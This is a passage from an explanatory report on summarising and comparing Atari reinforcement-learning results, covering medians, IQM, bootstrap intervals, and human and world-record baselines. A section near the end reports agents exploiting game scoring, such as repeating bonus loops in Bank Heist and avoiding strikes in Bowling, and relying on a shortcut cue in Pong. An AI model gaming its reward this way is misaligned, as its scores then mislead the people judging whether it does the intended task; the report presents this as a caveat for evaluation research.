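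For Wang's duelling agent, the three Atari-3 scores are 99.9%, 168.1% and 344.6%. Their converted values are 2.004, 2.228 and 2.539, and the weighted sum is 2.144, which converts back to 138%, compared with a true median of 151.5%. Atari-10 comes much closer, at about 150%. For the prioritised agent, the true median is 123.7%, and Atari-3 gives 129% while Atari-10 gives 139%, so the larger set isn't always more accurate. Both formulas rank the two agents correctly, but this is an easy test because the fitted data included results for agents of these types.

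Aitchison and colleagues also tested Atari-5 on results from a later paper that they had not used to fit it. It underestimated all four agents' medians, by 12.6% to 26.0%. Because these errors were similar, the average error was only 6.7% when scores were measured relative to the best agent, though two of the four agents swapped places in the ranking. Aitchison and colleagues therefore advise comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores.

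The formulas predict the median, so they share its weaknesses. Atari-5 is also poor at predicting results in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing those separately. An improvement in a game left out of a subset cannot change that subset's estimate. But because the weights are all positive, an agent that is better in every game can never get a lower estimate.

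The weights are also specific to one set of reference scores, whose human averages match the Wang table. Name This Game has more than half the weight in Atari-3, and its human average is about twice as high in the Wang table as in the 2015 one, so using the older score would inflate the estimate. The reference table also lists random play in Video Pinball as 0.0 points, so the normalised score is simply the agent's score divided by the human average, as Wang and colleagues calculated it for that game. This doesn't affect Atari-3, Atari-5 or Atari-10, which all leave out Video Pinball.

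### Ranks, wins and Elo ratings

Another approach is to ignore the size of the scores and use only their order. Gruslys and colleagues did this for Reactor, because they wanted every game to have the same weight. They ranked all the agents in each game, along with the human and random players, and averaged each one's rank over 57 games:

mean rank = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (position in each game), with 1 as the best.

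If tied agents each receive the average of their positions, the mean ranks in the eight-game example are 1.625 for C, 2.0 for A and 2.375 for B. The capped mean gives the same order, but mean rank requires neither a ceiling nor a human baseline.

They also calculated Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. An agent wins a game against another if it has the higher score, and the ratings are chosen to fit the win rates between all pairs. In the usual Elo formula, the chance that X beats Y is

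1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Y's rating − X's rating) ÷ 400)),

so a lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1. Gruslys and colleagues set the human's rating to zero. With no-op starts, random play was at −673.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Mean rank | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duelling | 373.1% | 151.5% | 5.19 | 143 |
| Prioritised | 434.6% | 123.7% | 6.11 | 70 |
| Prioritised and duelling | 591.9% | 172.1% | 5.44 | 126 |

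The combined agent is well ahead on both the mean and the median, but the plain duelling agent has the better rank and Elo rating. Head to head, the duelling agent won 29 games, lost 26 and tied two. Its 17-point Elo lead implies an expected win rate of about 52%, which is consistent with this record.

These measures respond to hard games that the median ignores. Reactor's 2,643.5 points in Montezuma's Revenge put it above every agent that scored zero there, and this counted as much as passing them in any other game. But these measures also count a tiny win the same as a huge one, so the duelling agent got one win over the combined agent for scoring 21.0 to 20.9 in Pong and one for scoring 50,254 to 932 in Seaquest. Mean rank also depends on which agents are in the table, so readers can't compare mean ranks from different papers.

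For two agents with several training runs each, Agarwal and colleagues suggest the probability of improvement. This is the chance that a run of X beats a run of Y in the same game, averaged over the games:

P(X > Y) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ P(X beats Y in one game).

Counting a tie as half a win, A has a 62.5% chance of beating B. This measure is easy to explain, but it ignores the size of the improvement. An agent that raised every score by 1% and one that doubled every score would both get 100%.

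### Measuring against the stronger of the human and the old agent

The improvement measure from Wang and colleagues also compares two agents, but keeps the size of the difference. With human-normalised scores, it becomes

improvement = (new − old) ÷ max(100%, old).

They used it for bar charts with one bar per game, where it works well. Averaging the bars lets one game dominate again. From A to B, the score in game 8 improves by (4,000 − 400) ÷ 400, or 900%, and the average change over eight games is 105%. From B to A, the score in game 8 falls by only 90%, and the average change is −2.5%. The average change therefore looks far larger when A is the baseline than when B is.

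A summary score is more informative alongside a count of wins, because a single average cannot show which kinds of games an agent improves on. Wang and colleagues compared their duelling agent with a conventional network of about the same size, trained in the same way. The duelling agent did better in 43 of 57 games, including 26 of the 30 that use all 18 actions. This supports their explanation that the design helps most when there are many actions to choose from.

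### One comparison under eight summaries

The prioritised agent had the higher mean, but the duelling agent had the higher median. The other summaries help to show which result was the exception. Apart from the medians, means and ranks, the figures below are new calculations from the printed scores for 57 games with no-op starts.

| Summary | Duelling | Prioritised |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 373% | 435% |
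| Median | 151% | 124% |
| Capped mean | 81% | 80% |
| IQM of game scores | 201% | 168% |
| 25th percentile | 71% | 74% |
| 75th percentile | 487% | 521% |
| Log average, scores in percent | 137% | 132% |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 5.19 | 6.11 |

The duelling agent scores higher on most of the measures in the table and won 37 of the 57 games. But its lead on the capped mean is only about one percentage point, and the prioritised agent is slightly ahead at both the 25th and 75th percentiles. The duelling agent's advantage is mainly in the middle of the distribution, which is what the median and IQM measure, so a paper that reported only the IQM would overstate the difference between the agents.

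Changing the formula for Video Pinball reversed some rankings on the mean, but it has no effect on the capped mean, the IQM or the percentiles.

### What recent papers report

Recent papers haven't settled on one summary, but the IQM is now a common choice alongside the mean and median. *ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the IQM and median over 40 Atari games with five training runs each, using the software that Agarwal and colleagues released. Its new learning method comes first on both. Other papers still use the mean or median, including the 2026 papers on ULD and Optimistic Policy Regularization from the previous section. These papers are too few to tell how common each choice is.

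The IQM and median both describe the middle of the distribution, so together they give a somewhat narrow summary. Adding the optimality gap or a low percentile would give readers more information about the games an agent still plays badly.

### Matching the summary to the question

| Question | Suitable summary |
|---|---|
| How close is the agent to human level, counting its worst games? | Capped mean or optimality gap |
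| How well does it do in the middle of the range? | IQM |
| Is it better at every level of performance, or only at some? | Score curve or several percentiles |
| How close is it to the best human results? | Clipped record mean |
| By what factor did its scores typically grow? | Log average, with the units stated |
| How often does it beat another agent? | Probability of improvement, mean rank or Elo |
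| Which games improved over an older agent? | Per-game improvement against the stronger of the human and the old agent |
| Roughly what would its 57-game median be? | Atari-3, Atari-5 or Atari-10 |

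## Putting an error range on the summary

A mean, median or IQM is a single number from a limited experiment. It would change if the researchers trained the agent again, tested it on other episodes, picked other games or used a different games tester for the human baseline. Most published error ranges cover only the variation between training runs.

### Where the variation comes from

Two training runs of the same agent can end with very different scores. Each run starts from a number called a seed, which sets the neural network's random starting values and other random choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists other causes of variation, including randomness in the game, the agent's exploration, the order in which it replays past experience, and graphics processors that don't always give identical results. It calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Reusing the same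 seeds doesn't remove the variation. Agarwal and colleagues trained one agent twice on each of 100 seeds, and the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated.

The test episodes add more noise. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), which introduced the SPR agent, notes that the standard test of 500,000 frames may contain as few as four complete episodes, because one episode can last 108,000 frames. It recommends testing on 100 episodes, however long they are.

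Running more test episodes measures one trained agent more precisely, but it doesn't show how the next training run will turn out. For their main Pong results, Lu and colleagues trained each agent once and reported the spread over 20 test episodes. In a later experiment, they trained the simulations with three different seeds. With one of these simulations, an improved version of TWISTER, the resulting agents averaged −8.3 points. The standard deviation between seeds was 10.5 points, or 30% of the gap between the human and random scores in the Wang table.

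When Agarwal and colleagues let the set of games vary as well as the runs, their error ranges became much wider. The wider ranges include uncertainty about how an agent would do on other games of the same kind, but researchers usually treat a benchmark's games as fixed.

### The Atari 100k case study

Agarwal and colleagues tested how far results from a few runs can mislead on Atari 100k, where papers typically reported three to five runs per game. Two of the five agents, DER and OTR, are versions of Rainbow tuned to learn from little play. CURL and DrQ learn from slightly altered copies of the screen, and SPR also learns to predict its own internal description of future screens. DrQ's code used unusual settings, such as having the agent choose 5% of its test actions at random, so Agarwal and colleagues added a version with standard settings, DrQ(ε).

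They trained each of the six agents 100 times on all 26 games, for a total of 15,600 runs, and did another 2,600 runs of DER. This took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what median a paper with only a few runs might have reported. In *RLiable*, a blog post about the work, Agarwal and Castro (2021) explain that the published medians were typically too high for CURL, DrQ and SPR and too low for DER.

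The 2020 SPR paper lists the medians from before the study. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reprints the results from the 100 runs for DER, DrQ(ε) and SPR, and *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) reprints those for CURL. *Learning to Play Atari in a World of Tokens* (2024) confirms that the CURL figures come from 100 runs.

| Agent | Earlier median | Runs per game | Median from 100 runs |
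|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 16.1% | 5 | 18.9% |
| CURL | 17.5% | 20 | 9.2% |
| DrQ | 26.8% | 5 | 31.3%, as DrQ(ε) |
| SPR | 41.5% | 10 | 39.6% |

CURL had been slightly ahead of DER, but its median from 100 runs is only half of DER's. CURL's published scores were the best of ten evaluations during training, which inflates scores by selecting lucky results. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, its results were far better than CURL's published ones. Chance is probably not the main reason for CURL's drop, since its published scores already came from 20 runs. Some of the other changes also have causes besides chance. DrQ(ε) has different settings from DrQ, and the new DER was a reimplementation with one setting changed.

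Two other rankings became less certain. With five runs per game, the 95% interval for DrQ(ε)'s lead over DER in median score was 0.01 to 0.21. That interval barely excludes zero, and the size of the improvement remains very uncertain. For SPR's lead over DrQ(ε), the interval was −0.09 to 0.18, so five runs were not enough to tell which was better.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that such a result is not evidence of "no improvement", because more runs can reveal a real improvement. Their example refers to SPR and DER, but the accompanying chart compares SPR with DrQ(ε), so "DER" is probably a mistake. *Deep RL at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), the slides for their conference talk, adds that even 30 to 50 runs may be too few for some comparisons.

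These intervals are for the difference between two agents. Using them to compare agents is better than checking whether the agents' separate intervals overlap, because those can overlap even when the difference is clearly above zero.

### Why a median from a few runs is noisy and biased

In DER's 100-run results, the median depends on the two middle games, Frostbite at 18.9% and Battle Zone at 19.0%. Frostbite is one of the games in which a few runs scored far above the rest, so with only three or five runs, one lucky run could raise its rank considerably. The IQM averages the middle half of all the scores, so good and bad luck in different games largely cancel out.

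The median is also biased, meaning it is wrong on average and not just in individual experiments. Suppose an agent always scores 20% in game A and 100% in game C, while each run of game B scores either 0% or 80% with equal chance. The long-run average in game B is 40%, so the true median across the three games is 40%.

| Runs per game | Possible averages in game B | Resulting medians | Average median |
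|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% or 80%, equally likely | 20% or 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 0%, 40% or 80%, with chances ¼, ½ and ¼ | 20%, 40% or 80% | 45% |
| Very many | 40% | 40% | 40% |

When the agent does badly in game B, the median falls no lower than 20%, because game A becomes the middle game, but when it does well the median can rise to 80%. The bias would go the other way if the agent always scored 50% in game C, since the median from one run would then average 35%. The mean of the three games has no such bias, because errors above and below the true value cancel on average.

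For SPR, the expected median from three runs differed from the 100-run value by about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for the IQM.

### The stratified bootstrap

Running every agent 100 times is rarely possible. Agarwal and Castro estimate that just five runs on 50 Atari games, at the full 200 million frames, take more than 1,000 days of graphics-processor time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the stratified bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty from the runs a researcher already has. "Stratified" means that the resampling takes place separately within each game. With N runs in each game, the steps are:

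1. For each game, draw N scores at random from its N runs, putting each score back after drawing it. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the summary, such as the IQM, from all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
4. Put the resulting summaries in order and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

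*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) follows this procedure with 56 games and three runs per game. To compare two agents, a researcher resamples both and records the difference each time.

*MHWA* (2026), named after the agent it introduces, reports the score of every run. The agent's three runs in Atlantis averaged 3,320,456, 1,078,588 and 673,156 points, or about 20,400%, 6,600% and 4,100% of human level with the Wang references. Resampling three runs with replacement leaves out the best one 30% of the time. The Atlantis average can fall anywhere from 4,100% to 20,400%, which alone could move the mean over the paper's 14 games by almost 1,200 percentage points. The IQM, which excludes all three scores, was 88.4%, with an interval of 73.6% to 103.1%, so the agent could be above or below human level.

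Three runs of one game can be resampled in only ten ways, ignoring order. Three runs of each of the 26 games in Atari 100k give 78 scores and an enormous number of combinations, so the method works much better for a summary than for a single game. In tests on DER, intervals for individual games needed at least 20 to 30 runs to contain the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals for the summaries needed only 5 to 10.

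With very few runs, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow because resampling can't produce a score outside the observed range. For a game's average over N runs, the bootstrap standard error is also smaller than the usual one by a factor of √((N − 1) ÷ N), which is 0.82 for three runs and 0.89 for five.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are more pessimistic about small numbers of runs. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 classic test problems, treated those results as the truth, and simulated smaller experiments by sampling from them. The bootstrap became reliable only at 10, 50 or 100 runs per problem, depending on how they weighted the problems and the reference algorithms. They used a stricter standard, requiring the intervals for all the algorithms to be right at once, so they divided the permitted 5% error rate by 112, the number of algorithm-problem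 pairs. Each interval then depended on extreme percentiles, which a few runs can't estimate well. Their result doesn't contradict the 5-to-10 guideline for one summary, but it is a warning for papers that rank many agents.

The accuracy of the interval also depends on what is resampled. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) found that, on benchmarks for agents that operate software, intervals treating related attempts as independent could miss the true value more than half the time. The equivalent mistake in Atari would be to resample the test episodes of one trained agent and present the result as the uncertainty of the training method.

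Even a correct interval for the IQM doesn't show how much one run may differ from another. The interval shrinks as researchers add runs, while the spread between runs stays the same. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In one task, 30% of PPO's runs failed, and these runs fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, divided by the range of possible scores.

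### Uncertainty in the human score

The stratified bootstrap resamples the agent's runs but keeps the reference scores fixed. Researchers can easily measure the random baseline again, but the human baseline in the 2015 table is one tester's average over about 20 episodes per game, and the calculation treats it as exact. If the tester's scores in a game had a standard deviation of 45% of their average, the standard error would be 45% ÷ √20, or about 10% of the average.

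The 2023 paper *Bigger, Better, Faster* introduced an agent called BBF and trained it 50 times on each of the 26 Atari 100k games. BBF averaged 370.6 points in Breakout, where random play averages 1.7. In the following table, only the human score for Breakout changes.

| Human score in Breakout | Human-random gap | BBF in Breakout | BBF's mean over 26 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.45 (10% lower) | 25.75 | 1,433% | 230.5% |
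| 30.5 (published) | 28.8 | 1,281% | 224.7% |
| 33.55 (10% higher) | 31.85 | 1,158% | 220.0% |

The effect can be larger in a game where random play scores well. In Krull, random play averages 1,598 points and the human 2,665.5, so 10% of the human score is 25% of the gap between them. Lowering the human score by 10% raises BBF's result in Krull from 621% to 827% and its mean by about 8 percentage points.

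If every human score had an independent standard error of 10%, BBF's mean would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points from this source alone. Errors in the same direction across all games would have a larger effect. A tester who scored 10% higher in every game would lower BBF's mean from 225% to 200% and its median from 92% to 83%. A tester who scored 10% lower would raise the median to 102%, which is above human level.

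More training runs can't reduce the uncertainty in the human scores. An error in a human score changes that game's weight in the mean, but not which agent is ahead in the game. A researcher could include this uncertainty by resampling the tester's episodes in each repetition and using the same new human scores for every agent. This would require the individual episode scores, which neither human table includes.

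Even then, the interval would cover only the chance variation in one tester's scores, and the choice of tester can matter much more. Using the human Boxing score from the 2015 table instead of the Wang table, with no other changes, would raise BBF's 26-game mean by 51 percentage points.

### Runs and intervals in recent papers

Recent papers often report intervals, but usually from three to five runs per game.

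| Paper | Games | Runs per game | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* | 56 | 3 | 95% stratified bootstrap intervals for the summaries |
| *NASDAQ* | 26 | 5 | 95% bootstrap interval for each game |
| Lu and colleagues, main comparison | 26 | 1 | Standard deviation over 20 test episodes in Pong |
| *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* | 10 | 5, or 4 for DreamerV3 | 95% bootstrap intervals for four summaries |
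| *MHWA* | 14 | 3 | 95% stratified bootstrap interval for the IQM |
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 5 | 95% bootstrap interval for the difference between the top two agents |

Two other papers on Atari 100k take a similar approach. *From Observations to Events* (2026) gives 95% stratified bootstrap intervals for the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses five runs per game and reports the IQM with a score curve.

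The intervals for individual games in *NASDAQ* show how imprecise an average over five runs can be. SPR averaged 180 points in Bank Heist, with an interval of 34 to 432, or 3% to 57% of human level. Even that interval may well be too narrow, because it is based on only five runs of one game.

Zhang and colleagues show why an interval for the difference is useful. ANO had the highest IQM at 93.5%, followed by PAPO at 92.9%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −10 to +11 percentage points, so the final scores don't show which is better. When they averaged scores over all of training, ANO led by 7.2 points, with a bootstrap probability above 99.9% that it was ahead.

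## Judging a claim of human-level or superhuman play

Atari researchers have used "human-level" for at least three different results: a score of 75% or more in most games, a median score above 100%, and a score above 100% in every game. "Superhuman" usually means any score above 100%, though some researchers reserve it for beating the human world record. An agent can meet one of these standards and still fall far short of another.

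### From 75% in most games to a median above 100%

Mnih and colleagues counted DQN as comparable to the professional tester in any game where its human-normalised score was at least 75%. DQN met this threshold in 29 of the 49 games, and this was their evidence for performance comparable to a professional's. With the threshold at 100%, it passes in 23, slightly less than half. The six games where it scored between 75% and 100% are Enduro, Fishing Derby, Up and Down, Ice Hockey, Q*bert and H.E.R.O.

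There is a case for a threshold below 100%, because an agent exactly as good as the tester would fall below the tester's average about half the time by chance. But in some games, 75% allows a much larger gap than chance would explain. In Private Eye, an agent could average 17,000 points fewer than the tester and still count as comparable.

DQN was above human level by its mean score (241%) but below it by its median (93.5%), because a few very high scores dominate the mean.

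Double DQN met the next standard, a median above 100%, with 114.7%. It did so despite playing no better than random in Gravitar, because the median doesn't depend on how low the worst scores are.

### Passing the tester in every game

Agent57 met the strictest of the three standards in 2020, scoring more than 100% in all 57 games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared it with several other agents, including MuZero, which learns a model of each game and uses it to search ahead through possible moves. The third agent below is a version of R2D2 that adjusts how much weight it gives to later rewards. R2D2 is a successor to DQN that adds a memory.

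| | Agent57 | MuZero | R2D2 (bandit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games above 100% | 57 | 51 | 54 |
| Mean | 4,766% | 4,999% | 5,462% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,041% | 2,358% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 89.9% | 96.9% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 0.03% | 93% |
| 20th percentile | 325% | 171% | 304% |
| 40th percentile | 1,091% | 1,173% | 1,299% |

MuZero's mean score is 232 percentage points higher than Agent57's, but 482 points of that mean come from one game, Beam Rider, where MuZero scored 27,469%. Its lead on the median has a broader basis, since it is also ahead at the 40th percentile.

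MuZero's capped mean implies that it averaged only about 4% across the six games in which it failed to pass the human baseline, and in Venture it did no better than random play. Fan suggests that searching ahead doesn't help when rewards are so rare that the outcomes being compared all look alike. Agent57 gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it has something to learn from before it earns any points. A controller adjusts how strongly that bonus influences its play.

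The Agent57 paper says in its text that MuZero had the highest mean and median, but its table lists higher values of both for R2D2 (bandit). This discrepancy doesn't affect the paper's main claim, because neither agent outscored the human tester in every game.

Agent57 passed the human tester's score in 51 games within 5 billion frames of training, but it needed 78 billion frames in Skiing, or about 41 years of play at the console's normal speed. The human score in Skiing, an average of −4,336.9, is unusually hard to beat because the best possible score, about −3,272, is only 108% on the human-normalised scale.

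Agent57's score in each game is also the peak of a training curve averaged over six runs. Choosing the peak favours scores that are high by chance, which matters most in games where the agent only just passed 100%.

### Different figures for the same agent

*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022) also lists results for Agent57, R2D2 and NGU, the agent that Agent57 builds on. Some of the paper's figures are very different.

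| Agent | Mean, Agent57 paper | Mean, Fan and Xiao | Median, Agent57 paper | Median, Fan and Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 4,762% | 1,933% | 1,933% |
| R2D2 | 4,622% | 3,373% | 1,936% | 1,342% |
| NGU | 3,422% | 3,169% | 1,360% | 1,175% |

The figures probably differ because they come from different training runs. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained R2D2 and NGU themselves and took the peak scores. Fan and Xiao list R2D2 with 10 billion frames of training and NGU with 35 billion, so they probably used scores from earlier papers. The tiny difference in Agent57's mean could come from rounding or from a different reference score in one game.

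The choice affects how large an advance Agent57 appears to be. Its median is 44% higher than R2D2's in Fan and Xiao's figures, but slightly lower in the Agent57 paper.

### World records as the reference

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, argues that beating the games tester is not enough to call an agent "superhuman". Developers of AI systems for Go and StarCraft II tested them against top professionals. For Atari, the 2019 paper uses record-normalised scores, which replace the human baseline with the world record.

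The records come from the Twin Galaxies website and cover 58 games. On the ordinary human-normalised scale, their median is about 4,400% and their mean is about 99,300%. An agent that scores 1,000% in a typical game is therefore far below the best human result.

How far the human baseline falls short of the record varies enormously. These percentages use the paper's reference scores:

| Game | Human baseline | World record | Baseline, record-normalised |
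|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | −4,336.9 | −3,272 | 92% |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 38 | 78% |
| Private Eye | 69,571.3 | 101,800 | 68% |
| Beam Rider | 16,926.5 | 999,999 | 1.7% |
| Asteroids | 47,388.7 | 10,506,650 | 0.4% |
| Video Pinball | 17,667.9 | 89,218,328 | 0.002% |

How well an agent must play to pass 100% varies by game, from nearly as well as anyone ever has in Skiing to slightly better than random in Video Pinball, where the human player scored little more than random play.

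Toromanoff and colleagues also proposed a set of test rules called SABER, which apply during both training and testing:

- The emulator uses sticky actions at the usual 25%.
- The agent chooses from all 18 actions and gets no separate signal when it loses a life.
- Episodes have no practical time limit, but end after five minutes without a reward.
- Researchers report the average of 100 consecutive training episodes at fixed points, up to 200 million frames.

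The most important difference from earlier tests is the lack of a time limit, because players set many of the records over several hours. In Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score mostly reflects how long it is allowed to play. The five-minute rule handles faults like the one in Battle Zone, where the game can freeze and keep running for more than 20 hours without awarding a point.

SABER sorts each game's result into one of five classes by record-normalised score: failing (below 1%), poor (1% to 10%), medium (10% to 50%), fair (50% to 100%) and superhuman (above 100%). Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow and their own agent, Rainbow-IQN. Both agents' results were failing or poor on most games.

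| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, games above record | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, games above record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

Rainbow's median score on the ordinary human-normalised scale was above 200%, but in a typical game its score was about 3% of the way from random play to the human record.

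Three of Rainbow-IQN's four superhuman results came from Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, where it was still playing and scoring after 100 hours. Outlasting every human is an achievement, but a narrow one. Fan objects to unlimited episodes because an agent can circle forever in a game like Kangaroo, and prefers a limit of 30 minutes. But that limit puts the agent at a disadvantage when the human record took hours to set. Neither rule is fair in every game, so it helps to report both results, as Toromanoff and colleagues did.

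### Counting broken records

Fan proposed counting the games in which an agent matches or beats the world record. Fan and Xiao used this count to evaluate GDI, a method that continually adjusts which exploratory strategies an agent uses to gather training data. Their best version, GDI-H³, broke 22 records after 200 million frames.

| | GDI-H³ | Agent57 | Muesli | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training frames | 200 million | 100 billion | 200 million | 200 million |
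| Records broken | 22 | 18 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean, human-normalised | 9,620% | 4,762% | 2,538% | 874% |
| Median, human-normalised | 1,146% | 1,933% | 1,077% | 231% |
| Mean, record-normalised | 154% | 126% | 76% | 28% |
| Median, record-normalised | 51% | 44% | 25% | 5% |
| Record-normalised mean, each game capped at 200% | 71% | 76% | 49% | 28% |

An agent's median human-normalised score is a poor guide to how many records it breaks. GDI-H³ and Muesli, an agent that combines direct learning with a learned model, have similar medians, but GDI-H³ broke 22 records and Muesli broke five.

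GDI-H³ scored below the human world record in 35 of 57 games, and in the median game it got only about halfway from the random baseline to the record. Its record-normalised mean of 154% therefore doesn't show that it generally beats the record. Agent57 has a higher mean when scores are capped, so GDI-H³'s higher uncapped mean depends on games where it beat the record by a wide margin.

In *Learnable Behavior Control*, Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) introduced LBC, a later agent that blends several learned strategies instead of choosing one at a time. They report a mean human-normalised score of 10,077.52% and 24 broken records within 1 billion frames, two more records than GDI-H³ but with five times as many frames.

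LBC broke 24 records in 2023, leaving 33 unbroken, though later agents may have reduced that number. Much of the 2026 work on Atari, including ULD and *NASDAQ*, gives agents far less training and compares them with the ordinary human baseline, so it isn't aimed at breaking records. The figure of 24 is therefore best treated as a result from 2023, not as the limit of what AI can do in these games.

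The count also has a weakness, because it gives no credit to an agent that reaches 99% of a record. All three papers that promote it share an author, Jiajun Fan, but the measure is simple enough for anyone to check from raw scores.

### Is either human reference fair?

One objection to the ordinary baseline is that a single tester can't represent humanity. Researchers also disagree about how good the player was. Mnih and colleagues describe a professional, Fan calls the usual human scores an average, and Toromanoff and colleagues call them a beginner's. Fan and Toromanoff and colleagues use scores that match the Wang table, whose player is undocumented.

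Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that the human baseline may understate what people can do, but defend it as a mark of reasonable performance. That seems right, because scoring above 100% in every game shows that an agent has no complete failures, even if the human tester was mediocre. But such scores don't support a claim about people in general, let alone the best players.

Comparing an agent with a world record understates its skill, because the record is one person's best result, perhaps after thousands of attempts, while the agent's score is an average. Suppose a player averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 20, and scores follow a normal distribution. The best of 1,000 games would be about 165 points. An equally skilled agent would average 61% of that record, ignoring the random baseline.

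"Superhuman" suggests a comparison with the best humans, and an agent whose average score beats the human record has met a very demanding test. An average below the record is harder to interpret, because the record is a single best score. A researcher could make the comparison more even by also reporting the agent's best episode and the number of episodes it played.

Some records are unreliable upper limits. Those for Beam Rider, Seaquest and Chopper Command are all 999,999, which looks like the limit of a six-digit display. Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate a few scores from other measures, such as distance driven in Enduro. In Asterix, the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million, so a nearly perfect agent can end an episode with almost any score.

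### Practice and reaction speed

DQN trained on about 38 days of play per game, roughly 460 times the two hours or so that the tester practised. Agent57's 100 billion frames amount to more than 52 years of play. Fan points out that nobody can have set a record after that much continuous play, because Atari games haven't existed for long enough.

One reply is that people bring everyday knowledge to a new game, so the tester didn't start from nothing. Another is that the score measures how well an agent plays after training, so the amount of practice matters only if the claim is about learning.

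Researchers can also test learning directly by limiting an agent's practice. The 100,000 steps in Atari 100k come to a little under two hours of play, close to the tester's practice time. Under that limit, BBF reached a median of 92% and a mean of 225%. An agent can therefore come close to the human baseline in a typical game with about the same playing time, at least on the benchmark's 26 games.

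Fan suggests dividing an agent's score by the number of frames it trained on. By this measure, GDI-H³ is about 1,000 times as efficient as Agent57. But the ratio favours agents that stop training early. Agent57 passed the human tester's score in 51 games during the first twentieth of its training, then spent most of the rest on a few difficult games. Comparing agents after the same number of frames avoids this problem.

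Reaction speed is harder to equalise. An agent can respond to every fourth frame without getting tired or distracted, and the emulator receives its choice immediately. Sticky actions add a delay, but it is far too short to match human reaction time.

Fast reactions are a real advantage in an action game, so a score can reasonably include them, but it is a mistake to treat that score as evidence of better strategy. The Breakout experiment with a camera and an emulated keyboard showed that direct access to the emulator can matter a great deal, although it changed the picture and controls as well as the timing.

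### Points without the intended play

An agent can also score well by doing something the game's designers didn't intend. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their Bank Heist agent learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. They saw similar loops in Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. These loops earned points steadily but kept the agents from finding better strategies.

In Bowling, the training method treated every reward above 1 as 1, so a large bonus for strikes was worth no more than a single pin. The agent therefore learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one.

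A high score is good evidence that an agent can earn points under the tested rules, but a separate measurement is needed to show whether it can do what the game seems to ask, such as rescuing a baby kangaroo. An agent that uses an exploit has still done what it was told to do, which was to maximise points, and it is hard to distinguish an exploit from a clever strategy. In Breakout, for example, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind it, which Mnih and colleagues call the optimal strategy.

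*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* measured progress towards the stated goals of Seaquest and Kangaroo by counting achievements described in the manuals, such as divers rescued and levels completed. Standard agents mostly shot enemies or fought off threats. The paper's own agents follow high-level rules written with the help of a language model. They made more progress towards the goals, and in most cases their scores were comparable or higher. These agents had information from the manual, so the result doesn't show that they are better at learning from the screen alone.

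### Changing the game after training

A more demanding test is to change a game slightly and see whether the agent can still play it. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, did this with HackAtari, software that alters Atari games by editing the console's memory during play. They focused on changes that should make a game easier for a person, or at least no harder, so a drop in an agent's score would be difficult to blame on a harder task.

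They trained agents on the original games and tested them on altered versions of 17 games without further training. The table below converts some of their raw scores into approximate human-normalised scores, using the reference scores for the original games. The IMPALA agent learns from many copies of a game at once and, in this study, had a more complex neural network than DQN.

| Change | DQN, original | DQN, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered |
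|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 421% | 8% | 1,046% | 258% |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 766% | −18% | 783% | −26% |
| Pong: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 112% | 16% | 84% | 76% |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 265% | 22% | 747% | 533% |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 91% | 0% | 111% | 118% |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 323% | −1% | 208% | −2% |

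The Pong result arises because the computer opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can work out where the ball is by watching the opponent's paddle. That clue disappears when the opponent stops moving. An agent that relies on the clue could score above 100% in the original game without having learned to follow the ball itself.

Every type of agent did worse across the altered games as a whole, though IMPALA's average stayed above human level. SCoBots, which receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels and choose actions with decision trees, had the smallest drop, about 20%.

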